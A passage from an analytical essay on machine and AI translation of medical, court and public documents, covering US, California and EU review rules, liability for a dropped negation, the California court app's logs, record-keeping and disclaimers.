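Mandatory review causes delays even if every reviewer is excellent. Professional translation commonly takes days, but a patient going home this afternoon needs instructions before leaving. If the hospital can't release an unreviewed translation, the family may get the instructions in English or not at all. Florencia Russ, a certified translator quoted by Runyon, describes the same problem in courts, which postpone hearings because there are too few translators and interpreters, especially for less common languages and in rural areas. As a result, people "may spend more time in limbo". Delay, like a bad translation, could harm a tenant facing eviction or a parent waiting for a custody decision.

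Money is also part of the problem. *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Irish courts spend about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting. Saving some of that would help the public if the savings paid for better checking of the most important documents, but not if the courts stopped paying anyone to check them.

Emerson (2026) argues in an Irish Times column, *Lost in translation*, that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. This is a persuasive reply to people who would ban it from anything serious, but the emergency department may be one of the easiest places to justify it, because the patient can't wait and staff are usually there to notice confusion and ask again. A council sending out a benefits form has weeks to get the translation right, and its staff won't be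 there when someone misreads it.

The case against mandatory review is also stronger for some languages than for others. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 Spanish-speaking families a month and its translators can review only 30 sheets in time. If every translation needs review, 70 families go home with English instructions. The hospital could instead review the 30 sheets with the most dangerous content, such as new medicines or unusual free text, and release the rest as labelled AI translations. Given the Seattle results for Spanish, this would probably protect more people. If the tool is as poor as Seattle's was in Somali, an interpreter should go through the instructions by telephone instead. Some hospitals do not have this choice, because US health rules require human review of critical documents.

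Hospitals can also shorten the wait without giving up review. Most of the Seattle sheets consisted of standard template phrases. If translators check those phrases once, the hospital can reuse them for every family, and only the sentences the doctor adds need checking on the day. At the speeds measured in Finland, a reviewer on call could check a few added sentences in a couple of minutes. Keeping a reviewer on call for every language would be expensive, but it might be realistic for the two or three a hospital uses most.

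### Deciding which texts to review

Vieira proposes several factors for deciding when AI translation is acceptable. Four concern the text: how stable it is and whether people will reuse it, how urgently they need it, how many people will read or hear it, and what legal value it has or might acquire. A surgical consent form and an urgent message to a relative illustrate these factors.

| Factor | Consent form for a common operation | Message that a patient's operation has moved to 2 pm today |
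|---|---|---|
| Stability | The hospital uses the same wording for years | The message is useless by the evening |
| Urgency | The hospital can prepare it months ahead | The family needs it within minutes |
| Number of readers | Hundreds or thousands of patients | One family |
| Legal value | The signature is meant to serve as a record of consent | Little, unless someone later complains |

For the consent form, all four factors favour professional translation. Vieira sees very few good reasons to use machine translation at all for a text like this. A professional can produce a good translation from an AI draft, but the draft might save a few hours on a form that the hospital will use for years. That is a small benefit for any added risk that the translator will miss a mistake because it reads fluently. The hospital should also pay a second person to revise the translation. If the full process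 costs £300 and 1,000 patients sign the form, it costs 30p per patient.

For the message, AI translation is reasonable. Vieira adds some conditions for using it:

- The risk of not using it should be greater than the risk of using it.
- The recipient should know that software produced the translation.
- The people affected should agree to its use as far as possible.
- Staff should keep the original wording simple and combine the translation with other ways of communicating where this makes it safer.

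A nurse could write "The operation is now at 2 pm today. Please come to Ward 6", add that software translated the message, and include a phone number. The nurse can easily check the time and ward number in the translation, even without being able to read the language.

The nurse may also want to tell the family that the patient must not eat before the operation. This message is just as urgent, but it could be dangerous if the translation omits "not". The nurse can send the time and place by AI translation and use a telephone interpreter for the instruction about food. If no interpreter is available, the nurse could ask the family to explain in their own words what the patient may eat, though their reply will probably have to go through the same tool.

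The factors can also conflict. A flood warning is urgent, but a mistake in it could be very serious because thousands of people may act on it. Vieira does not give the factors fixed weights, and it is hard to see how anyone could. In this case the council can avoid much of the conflict by having professionals translate a standard warning in advance, so that staff only have to fill in the place and time when the river rises.

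## Legal duties to review and liability for errors

Institutions applying Vieira's factors can choose which translations a person should check, but for most US hospitals, a federal regulation already determines part of that choice.

### The US health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, forbids discrimination in health programmes, including by national origin. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out in regulations what this means for people with limited English. In 2024 it added its first clause on machine translation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), which appears in *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The clause applies to health programmes that receive federal money, such as payments from the public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid, so it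 binds nearly all hospitals, clinics and health insurers.

The clause requires a qualified human translator to review a hospital's machine translation when any one of three conditions applies. Because it applies only if the hospital uses machine translation, it does not oblige the hospital to translate a discharge sheet. Any such obligation comes from a broader duty to take "reasonable steps" to give patients with limited English, and their companions, meaningful access to care.

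| Trigger in the rule | Example on the discharge sheet | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of the reader | Symptoms that should bring the patient back to the emergency department | Yes, because the patient may not get care in time without them |
| "Accuracy is essential" | The doses and the warning about the painkiller | Yes |
| The source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language" | Names of medicines and medical abbreviations | Probably |

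"Do not take ibuprofen" is neither complex nor very technical, so a hospital that sent only difficult-looking passages for review could miss it, even though the second trigger covers it. A line about parking would not require review by itself, but the clause requires a review of "the translation", and the third trigger refers to the source document. The safest reading is that if one passage is about doses, the whole sheet must be reviewed.

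*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, explains who may do the review. A qualified translator has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, can translate accurately and impartially with the necessary specialist vocabulary, and follows the profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality. This definition does not specify a degree, examination or length of experience, so it is looser than the ISO standard for post-editing. However, the office warns that an employee's own claim to know a language is not enough. A Vietnamese-speaking nurse could review the sheet if the hospital had tested the nurse's written Vietnamese and medical vocabulary, but not just because the nurse grew up speaking the language.

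Hiring a translation firm does not remove this responsibility. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, written for the National Health Law Program, an advocacy organisation, that the hospital must make sure its contractors are qualified. They also read the clause as covering speech-based tools, whereas the civil rights office describes machine translation as text-based. This disagreement matters less on a ward than it might seem, because a separate clause requires the hospital to offer a qualified interpreter whenever a conversation needs one.

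The regulation has no emergency exception for machine translation, but the office allows for one in its letter. If an ambulance worker has no other way to communicate with a patient, it may be reasonable to use a translation tool first and have a qualified translator check the output as soon as practicable. A routine discharge is unlikely to qualify if the hospital can call a telephone interpreter. Where none of the triggers applies, the office advises hospitals to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter is the office's interpretation of the law and is not binding.

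### What counts as a review

The clause does not define "reviewed". A translator who skims the Vietnamese for odd wording, without comparing it with the English, might claim to have reviewed the sheet but would probably overlook the missing "not". The clause also sets no minimum review time and does not require a second reader or require the hospital to keep proof of the review. HHS requires the hospital to have written language access procedures that list its translated materials and their dates of issue, but the list need not include who reviewed each translation or what that person corrected.

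Another part of the regulation partly fills this gap by requiring language assistance to be free, "accurate and timely", and to protect the patient's privacy. A sheet that still lacks the "not" after review is inaccurate, so a reviewer's signature should not end an investigation. A nurse who pastes a patient's details into a free translation website may create a privacy problem even if the translation is perfect. To be both accurate and timely, the hospital could have an interpreter explain the English sheet by telephone on the day and send the reviewed Vietnamese version afterwards.

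The rule is harder to apply to hospital websites. *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, 2026) found that about 15% of 153 hospital websites in 80 randomly selected counties offered machine translation. A typical website tool translates a page when a visitor asks for it, so no translator can review the result first. This is harmless for visiting hours, but if the page explains how to apply for free care, the first trigger applies and the hospital would need a stored translation that somebody has checked.

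### Enforcement in 2026

The clause was still in the online code on 20 July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated (cancelled) parts of the 2024 regulations. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* describes those parts as the ones that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, so the decision did not affect translation.

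A later change is harder to assess. In October, KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covered a final HHS rule on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the general ban on discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The rule ends the use of disparate impact, the theory that a policy can be discriminatory because it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. The duty to review a translation should not depend on this theory, since the Section 1557 regulations specifically require review. But the theory has long supported the broader argument that failing to help people with limited English is a form of national origin discrimination. A government that rejects that argument may not put much effort into enforcing the review requirement.

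The HHS Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and, if it finds a violation, first seeks voluntary compliance. If that fails, the hospital can have a hearing, after which the department can withdraw funding or refer the case to the Justice Department. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reports that funding cuts for hospitals are extremely rare. Melanie Fontes Rainer, who directed the office from 2022 to 2025, explained that taking money from a hospital also affects the people who need its care.

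According to a 2024 Bloomberg Law article that the Commission cites, the office had 91 investigators for more than 6,000 hospitals, and a complaint could take up to four years to resolve. The backlog then grew from 6,532 cases at the end of the 2024 fiscal year to 13,274 in May 2025. HHS did not answer the Commission's questions, so the report does not show how many of these cases concern language.

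In one delayed case, a Spanish-speaking patient had to use Google Translate on her phone because her kidney specialist's practice did not provide an interpreter. She complained to the civil rights office and heard nothing until her lawyer contacted it about seven months later. Nearly a year after her complaint, the office closed the case because the practice had shut down.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) still enforces some communication duties, and in September it announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department. That case concerned disability rather than translation, so it is weak evidence that a hospital would face consequences for an unreviewed translation of a discharge sheet.

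### Conflicting federal advice

Other federal bodies have given mixed advice on AI translation. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The new order does not require any agency to change its services. The following month, the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 language access guidance for organisations that receive federal money, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224 "Designating English as the Official Language of the United States"*. In July, the department suspended LEP.gov, a government website on language access, according to a notice on its *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page.

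In *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Office of the Attorney General, 2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi tells agencies how to apply the order. She encourages them to consider English-only services where the law allows, and to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. She also says they should translate mission-critical information accurately and add a note that the English version is authoritative. The memo does not explain how to establish accuracy, and it does not mention human review.

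Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* quotes an instruction in the government's own guide to translation technology that "all translations should be checked by a competent human translator". The Justice Department did not tell Nextgov how agencies should manage the risks.

In December 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which helps other agencies buy goods and services, updated its advice on buying translations. Its *Translation and Interpretation Services SIN 541930 Ordering Guide* (2025) advises against machine translation for vital documents, such as applications and consent forms, unless a qualified translator reviews the result. As an example of good quality control, the guide describes a supplier that has at least two qualified translators approve every translation and can identify each of them. But the guide also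 repeats Bondi's advice to save money with technology.

GSA warns that publishing unreviewed translations of vital documents may breach an agency's language access plan. The warning is a weaker deterrent because not every agency still has one. GSA's *Language Services Policy* (2025) rescinded the agency's own plan three months before the warning and replaced it with a policy based on the new order.

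In May 2026, the Commission on Civil Rights, an independent, bipartisan body, accepted that AI can reduce costs but recommended quality checks such as human reviewers. It also endorsed Bondi's call for accurate translation of mission-critical information, so the two positions are compatible in principle, as long as agencies do not save money by cutting the reviewers.

The conflict changes little for hospitals. Bondi tells agencies to comply with existing law, and a memo cannot repeal a regulation. Youdelman and de Kervor also conclude that the president's order leaves hospitals' duties intact. By contrast, a US housing office with a form like the one about property held in trust would have to rely on Title VI, which contains no clause on machine translation. The Justice Department has withdrawn the guidance that explained what Title VI required.

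Some public bodies have accepted stricter terms in agreements with the Justice Department. Language Access Advocates' *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter to the state's court administrators, cites two of them. In May 2024, Cherry Creek School District in Colorado agreed to a definition of translation that requires a human translator and excludes automated software such as Google Translate. Fort Bend County in Texas agreed not to rely solely on automatic translation services for written materials. These terms bind only the district and the county. The letter goes too far in suggesting that government agencies have rejected machine translation as a way to comply with civil rights law, since HHS allows it with human review.

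### California's rule for its courts

California's court rule 10.430 requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. A related standard, 10.80, addresses judges' use of it in deciding cases. According to the advocates' summary, courts must not enter confidential information into public AI systems or use AI in ways that discriminate unlawfully. Staff and judges should check AI output for accuracy and correct any errors.

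An LLM that translates a court notice is clearly generative AI. It is less obvious whether an older NMT engine is, although it also generates text. The advocates argue that the same safeguards should apply to all AI translation tools because the risks are similar and the products increasingly overlap. This seems right, since a court clerk may not know which kind of model a translation app uses, and a wrong date can harm a defendant in either case.

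A duty to verify accuracy is useful only if the person who has it can read both languages. From about 2020, at least 32 California courts used a voice-to-text translation app at counters and self-help centres. Advocates obtained transcripts through public records requests. In one exchange, a Spanish speaker asked for the final document in a driving under the influence (DUI) case, apparently for an immigration application. The app turned "DUI" into "IUD", a contraceptive device, and translated the phrase for immigration papers as "paperwork". The clerk asked whether the case was new or old and eventually told the person that the court had no case for them.

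The clerk could see that "IUD" made no sense but had no way to find out what the person had said. A Spanish-speaking colleague would probably have understood at once. The advocates chose their examples to support a complaint, so the examples do not show how often the app failed.

Rule 10.430 also requires a court to disclose its use of AI when a work it gives to the public consists entirely of generative AI output. Read literally, the rule doesn't require disclosure if a translator corrects one sentence in a ten-page leaflet, even if nobody has checked the rest. A court could close this loophole with its own policy requiring disclosure unless someone has compared the full translation with the source.

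### Translation rights in EU criminal cases

Under Directive 2010/64/EU, people who do not understand the language of criminal proceedings against them have a right to written translations of essential documents. The authorities must provide these free of charge and within a reasonable time. Charges, judgments and decisions to deprive someone of liberty are always essential, and the authorities decide case by case whether other documents are.

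The 2010 directive does not mention machine translation. Article 3(9) requires translations to be of a quality "sufficient to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings", so that defendants know the case against them and can defend themselves. A defendant can complain that a translation falls short of this standard. The standard does not rule out an AI draft, but a system's good average score does not count towards meeting it. If the translation of the charge replaces "accused" with "troublemaker", the court has to consider how that error affected the defendant's understanding.

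Article 5 requires EU countries to take concrete measures to ensure quality, and to try to set up registers of independent, qualified translators and interpreters. The EU's Court of Justice applied this article in 2021, in case C-564/19, which concerned an interpreter at a police interview in Hungary. The court held that national courts must be able to review the quality of interpretation. It also held that they may not convict defendants in their absence if they cannot establish how good the interpretation was, and therefore whether the defendants learned of the accusation in a language they understand. The same reasoning would create difficulties for a prosecutor who relied on an AI translation and kept no copy.

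The directive does not help a patient, a tenant or an asylum seeker, because it covers only criminal proceedings and European arrest warrants.

### Translation under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The uses listed in Annex III include helping judges research and interpret facts and law, and helping authorities examine asylum applications, including the reliability of evidence. The annex does not list translation as a separate use.

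A system intended for one of these uses can still fall outside the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. A system can qualify by performing only a preparatory task. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the translation of initial documents as an example.

The example fits an asylum officer who uses AI to sort foreign-language papers and sends the important ones to a professional. It fits much less well if the officer reads only the AI translation of an applicant's statement and rejects the claim because the AI changed "I" to "we". The officer is then judging the applicant's credibility from the AI's wording. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so an authority would be unwise to treat all translation as preparatory.

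The classification determines whether the Act requires human oversight. For high-risk systems, the institution must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They should also be aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions. Under Article 25, an institution also takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general tool in a way that makes the tool high-risk. An asylum office that builds a general translation model into its system for assessing evidence could therefore become responsible for risk management and technical documentation that it had expected the supplier to handle.

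The Act originally set the duties on Annex III systems to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so institutions should check the consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

The uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act do not include translating a discharge sheet. A hospital in the EU may have duties under national health law, but the Act has no equivalent of the US requirement that a qualified translator review the sheet.

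The transparency rules in Article 50 of the Act apply to more systems. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning are exempt. Providers of translation tools could argue that this exemption covers them because a translation by definition preserves the meaning, even though every word is new. The argument is weaker when a tool mistranslates, for example by dropping a "not", but it would not make sense to apply the marking rule only to mistranslations.

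Institutions must also disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. If this duty covers translations, it would apply to a council's unreviewed AI translation of a flood warning. It would not normally apply to a translated discharge sheet, because the hospital gives it to one family and does not publish it.

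As in the US health rule, much depends on what counts as a review. A council has a good reason to leave out the label if a translator has compared the flood warning with the original. But if a manager approved the warning without being able to read it, that manager exercised little control, and leaving out the label would remove the only sign that readers should be careful.

### Liability for a missing "not"

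Rules about review do not automatically entitle an injured person to compensation. If the patient follows the Vietnamese discharge sheet, takes ibuprofen and returns to hospital with a bleeding stomach, they would probably claim negligence. The law varies between countries and US states, but the patient generally has to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury.

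| Party | Strongest argument against it | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It gave a patient medical instructions that nobody had checked | A reviewer might have missed the error too |
| Reviewer or translation firm | It approved a sheet that reversed a warning | The hospital allowed too little time, or the contract limits the firm's liability |
| Certifying translator | The signed statement vouched for the accuracy of the sheet | The hospital changed the text after certification |
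| Provider | Its software reversed the meaning of a plain sentence | It warned customers that errors occur and advised human oversight |

The hospital is the most likely defendant. It treated the patient, chose the tool or failed to control its use, and is usually liable for its employees' negligence, including the nurse's. In the United States, the patient could cite the missing review as evidence of poor care. The hospital might reply that the review clause is meant to prevent discrimination and does not set a medical standard, but it would still have to explain why it ignored a federal rule about this risk.

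An organization is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its translation software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information about refunds from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The case involved a small sum and did not concern translation, but a hospital that blamed its translation tool would face the same objection.

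Older malpractice cases also suggest that relying on whatever language help is at hand can be expensive for healthcare providers. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a study that found 35 US malpractice and negligence cases involving significant language barriers between 2005 and 2009. The cases cost more than $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees, an average of at least $143,000 each. In 32, the healthcare provider had not used a competent interpreter. In 12, family members or friends had interpreted, including two children. These cases are mostly about interpreting and predate modern AI translation, so they are only an indirect guide to how a court would treat the discharge sheet.

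### Would a reviewer have caught it?

Causation may be the hardest thing for the patient to prove. If the hospital skipped the review, the patient has to show that a review would probably have prevented the injury, which in a civil case usually means a probability above 50%. In the test by Sarti and colleagues, professionals working without highlights corrected only 44% of the planted critical errors. Taken at face value, this figure means the claim would fail, because a reviewer would probably not have corrected the error.

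The result changes if the hospital should have used two reviewers, as in GSA's example of good quality control. If each has a 44% chance of correcting the error and they work independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

`1 − (1 − 0.44)² ≈ 69%`

The second reviewer may overlook the same things as the first, so the real figure could be lower. A court should ask what a competent reviewer would have done with this sheet, rather than decide the case from an average like this. A reversed warning in a short list is easier to notice than an unfamiliar acronym in a research abstract. The patient could also argue that without a reviewer the hospital should have called an interpreter, who would have worked from the correct English.

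### Reviewers, certificates and contracts

If a reviewer checked the sheet but missed the error, the hospital may try to recover some of the money from the reviewer. This is difficult if the reviewer is an employee. If the reviewer is an outside firm, recovery depends largely on the contract. GSA advises agencies to assign liability and specify how to settle disputes, and expects suppliers to be willing to guarantee the quality of their work.

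A contract that makes a reviewing firm liable for errors may still leave the hospital with most of the loss. Suppose a firm charges £40 to review a translated sheet and limits its liability to ten times the fee. If a patient's claim costs the hospital £50,000, it can recover only £400 from the firm. A low fee for reviewing text in which errors could be dangerous may therefore mean that the hospital is keeping the risk. The hospital could negotiate a higher limit, but the firm would then have good reason to charge more or spend longer on each review.

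A translator who certifies a text has vouched for it, so they cannot defend an error by saying it came from an AI draft. If they sign without comparing the translation with the original, they have vouched for something they do not know, even if the translation is right. But the certificate does not release the hospital from its own duties. It also covers only the version the translator saw, so if a doctor later adds a sentence to the English and a nurse translates it by machine, that sentence is not certified.

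### Claims against the provider

The patient never accepted the translation provider's terms, so those terms do not directly remove the patient's rights. They mainly affect what the hospital can recover from the provider. Because DeepL does not guarantee accuracy and may require a customer at fault to cover other people's claims, the hospital could end up paying both the patient and the provider.

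A negligence claim by the patient against the provider would also be difficult. The provider did not know the patient, and the patient would have to show what a reasonable company should have done differently. Microsoft, for example, could point to its advice that translation of medical records should include human oversight. That defense would be weaker if Microsoft's advertising had encouraged the hospital to use the tool without review.

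Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on product liability will make some claims easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The provider cannot exclude its liability to that person by contract.

One error may not prove that a translation system is defective. The legal test is how much safety people are entitled to expect, and people in the industry know that translation software makes mistakes. A claim would be stronger if the system regularly dropped negations from medicine instructions, especially if the company had advertised it for hospitals. This is another reason to publish rates of critical errors for each language, because without them an injured patient would struggle to show that an error was part of a pattern.

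The discharge sheet itself is unlikely to count as a defective product. In a 2021 case against the publisher of the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product under the earlier directive. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. A patient would therefore have to direct a product liability claim at the software rather than the words it produced.

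The new directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. The applicant who loses help with her rent because a form asked about a *fideicomiso* could not claim compensation under the directive. She would have to challenge the council's decision or find another legal basis for her claim.

A claimant who wins a case against a freelance translator with few assets may receive nothing unless the translator is insured. Professional indemnity insurance covers losses from mistakes at work, subject to the policy's conditions. A translator who described their work to the insurer as ordinary translation, but now mostly post-edits AI output, should ask whether the policy covers post-editing. A hospital should ask its own insurer whether it is covered for unreviewed translations, and should require proof of insurance from any reviewers it hires.

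## Records, notices and complaints

A patient who complains or sues over a translated discharge sheet needs evidence of where the error came from. California's courts kept such evidence for a translation app at their counters, and outsiders later used that evidence to find out what had gone wrong with the app.

### The log of California's court app

The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, gave them an app named CA Courts Translator. A clerk and a member of the public each spoke or typed in their own language, and the app transcribed and translated their words. According to slides in the council's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025), the app launched in July 2021 and offered more than 130 languages. It used Google's neural machine translation engine, with a customised Google model for Spanish. The slides advise staff to use the app only for short,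 simple exchanges, and only when no other language help is reasonably available.

Language Access Advocates say it started in about 2020 and count at least 32 county courts over the years, while the slides list 28. The earliest log entries the advocates published date from August 2021, which fits the Council's launch date better.

Legal aid groups began requesting records from the Council and 13 county courts in December 2023. They first made their findings public in August 2026, according to California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026). A California Courts notice lists the app's last day as 24 April 2026, more than three months earlier.

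The log shows what the clerk saw in the exchange described earlier, where "DUI" (driving under the influence) became "IUD". The first message read, "Yes, I have an IUD", followed by a request for "an end to the paperwork due to paperwork".

When the clerk asked whether this was for a new case or an old one, the person said it was for a new one, in which a lawyer needed proof that the person had paid. They added that they were *en trámite de papeles*, meaning that they were applying for immigration papers, but the clerk received "in the process of paperwork". The clerk asked whether the person wanted copies of their records and said the court had no cases for them. The "new case" was probably the immigration matter, so the clerk may have looked for something the court never had.

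The log also helps locate the error. The app transcribed the person's words as *tengo un DIU hay*. *DIU* is the Spanish abbreviation for IUD, so the app translated its transcript correctly, and the mistake came earlier, when it converted speech into text. *Hay* sounds like the English word "eye", so *DIU hay* sounds close to the English letters D-U-I. In another exchange, somebody typed "diguay" for the same thing. The person at the counter almost certainly said "DUI", but nobody can confirm this from a written log. A better translation model would not have helped, given the same transcript.

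The log pages that the advocates attach make two of their other examples look less serious. In one, a clerk tried to explain how to ask for a lower fine, but the app produced "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated that into Spanish. The advocates describe the instructions as incomprehensible, but the clerk tried again 18 seconds later and the app correctly translated "ask the judge to reduce the fine". In the other, a Punjabi speaker's statement about not having much money became "I have so much money", but about half a minute later the same person's words came through as "I have no money". People in a conversation can sometimes correct a missing "not", but a family reading a printed sheet at home cannot.

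Other conversations ended badly. After the app produced "Honda navi" and "Not alive handanovic", one clerk told the person "you don't make sense" and then "We're done." The advocates suspect that the app had misidentified the language.

The Council kept pursuing the idea when it closed the app, inviting companies to supply a "next-generation" voice translator (Judicial Council of California, 2026). However, Sleap (2026) reported in *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* that the Council cancelled the statewide plan in October and said the service must first undergo a review of its accuracy and efficiency. This decision neither confirms nor refutes the advocates' examples, which the Council does not appear to have answered individually in public. San Diego's court told Sleap that one of its offices had used the app about once a month, that the app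 struggled with fast speech, and that clerks preferred a telephone service.

### Why the courts' own checks were not enough

According to the Council's slides, a specialist reviewed all the Spanish exchanges to help improve the app. The advocates say nobody did this for the other languages. These reviews may improve the software, but they don't help a person who has already left with the wrong answer unless somebody contacts them.

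The courts also surveyed their staff. In the 18 responses that the advocates published, the app's average score for quality and accuracy was about 7, apparently out of 10. Two people gave it a 10, though one of them reported not having needed to use it yet. Eight people, including the one who reported not having needed the app, said they had needed a human interpreter for a legal question. Some described specific problems, such as mistranslated legal terms and voices picked up from the next counter, and these comments were more useful than the scores.

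Still, an app that keeps a log has an advantage over the alternatives some courts used. The advocates report that a court office in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English restraining-order packet and told her to complete it with Google Translate. If the translation was wrong, the court would have only her English answers. Closing a poor official app could push more people towards tools that leave the court no record of the translation.

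### A record for the discharge sheet

The published pages of the California log give the time, the two languages, which side was speaking, whether that side used a microphone or keyboard, the transcript and the translation. They contain no sound recording, model version or note of what happened next. A written medical translation needs a fuller record, because several people may handle the text before the patient gets it.

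The entries below are invented. *Không* is a Vietnamese word for "not".

| Field | Entry for the discharge sheet | Question it answers after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Do not take ibuprofen. | Did the doctor's English contain the warning? |
| Raw output | *Dùng ibuprofen* ("Take ibuprofen"), without *không* | Did the software lose the "not"? |
| System and version | Hospital translation tool, model 4.2 | Had the hospital tested this model, and which other sheets came from it? |
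| Prompt or glossary | No prompt; ward glossary of 12 March | Could the hospital's own instructions have caused the error? |
| Edits | Ward name and one date corrected | Did the reviewer change the ibuprofen line? |
| Reviewer and qualification | Lan Tran, staff translator, passed the hospital's medical Vietnamese test in 2024 | Was this person able to recognise the error? |
| Date and time | 9 April 2026: translated 14:05, reviewed 14:20 to 14:26, printed 14:40 | Did the review come before the family left, and how long did it take? |
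| Approval | Ward manager J. Ellis, who reads no Vietnamese, after seeing that the review was complete | Who released the sheet, and on what basis? |

An investigator could learn from this record that the doctor's English wording was correct, the software dropped the "not" and a qualified reviewer missed the error. The review took six minutes. The Finnish translators described earlier would take about nine minutes to post-edit a sheet of typical length, so the investigator should ask how many other sheets the reviewer had to check that afternoon.

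The source, the raw AI output and the printed sheet are most useful together. If the printed sheet is missing a "not", the first of the three versions without it shows where the error entered the text.

| English source | Raw output | Printed sheet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" present | Missing | Missing | The software dropped it and the reviewer missed it |
| "Not" present | Present | Missing | Somebody deleted it while editing or copying |
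| "Not" missing | Missing | Missing | The doctor left it out |
| "Not" present | Missing | Present | The reviewer caught the error |

If the hospital keeps only the printed sheet, it cannot tell the first three cases apart. The fourth will never lead to a complaint, but it is worth recording because it shows that the tool drops negations.

Some fields will be hard to fill in. Many providers do not give customers a meaningful version number, so the hospital may have to rely on the date and on test sentences it runs regularly. The council that translated "trust" as *fideicomiso* would also need a field for reasons, because a list of edits shows which word somebody chose but not why. For speech, the record would ideally include the audio, but recording people at a court counter creates a new privacy problem. A simpler safeguard is to show speakers the transcript of their words and ask them to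 confirm it before the software translates it.

Good records also let a hospital help patients who have not complained. Once it knows about the ibuprofen error, it can search for every sheet where the English contains "do not" and the Vietnamese lacks *không*. The search would also find some correct sheets, because Vietnamese has other ways to express a prohibition, so a Vietnamese reader would have to check the results. The hospital could then call the families who received dangerous sheets before anyone else takes the wrong painkiller.

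A translation tool built into the hospital's records system could save the first four fields and the times automatically. A nurse who uses a free website on a phone would have to record them by hand. At a minimum, the nurse could put the English text and a copy of the translation in the patient's file, with the name of the tool and the time. The file is a better place for them than the provider's logs, which may contain no text or disappear after a few days.

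### Notices for readers

Records help people who investigate an error later, but the family and the next doctor need information when they read the translated sheet.

Vieira argues that institutions should declare machine translation whenever they use it, and gives the example of a health worker who translates a patient's medical history by machine and enters it in the record. The worker should keep the original text beside the translation and add a note saying that the translation was made by software and should be read with caution. The original is more valuable than the note, because a later doctor who doubts an entry can ask a translator to check it against the original. With only the note, the doctor would know that the entry might be wrong but could not correct it.

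A notice has to be in a language the reader knows. A protocol from the Judicial Council of California (2024) requires warnings about machine translation on the Council's own materials to be in the user's primary language and translated by a qualified provider. A machine-translated warning could contain the same kinds of errors it warns about.

California's sample notice for court websites warns that Google Translate "can result in mistakes and give you the wrong information", and recommends checking with the court, its self-help centre or a lawyer. This is good advice if somebody at the self-help centre can answer, but according to the advocates, the San Benito County court's website tells people to bring their own interpreter there.

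For the discharge sheet, a human translator could prepare a notice once, and the hospital could then print it on every Vietnamese sheet that needs it:

*Software translated this sheet from English. Nobody has checked the translation. Before you take any medicine, call Ward 6 on this number and say "Vietnamese". An interpreter will go through the sheet with you.*

The family can act on the notice only if the hospital has an interpreter available. If a qualified translator has compared the texts, the hospital should say so on the notice and give the date. If it prints the same warning on checked and unchecked sheets, families will learn to ignore it.

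### Why a disclaimer is not a substitute for review

In 2011 guidance, the US Justice Department strongly discouraged machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added", according to *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for the National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts. The department published the guidance on LEP.gov, a site it has since suspended, so the guidance may no longer reflect federal policy.

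The department's argument is still good. A family that reads "this translation may contain mistakes" does not know that the ibuprofen line is one of them. They may trust the whole sheet anyway, or distrust all of it and ignore a correct warning about when to return to hospital. With the disclaimer, the hospital admits that the translation may be wrong, but the family still has the same wrong instruction. The US health rules that require review of critical translations make no exception for sheets with a disclaimer.

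A notice may be all the protection a reader needs if the text is about visiting hours. In an emergency, a patient who can't wait for a reviewer is much better off knowing that nobody has checked the text. But for doses and warnings, the hospital should also have the text reviewed or have an interpreter explain it.

### The National Center for State Courts guide

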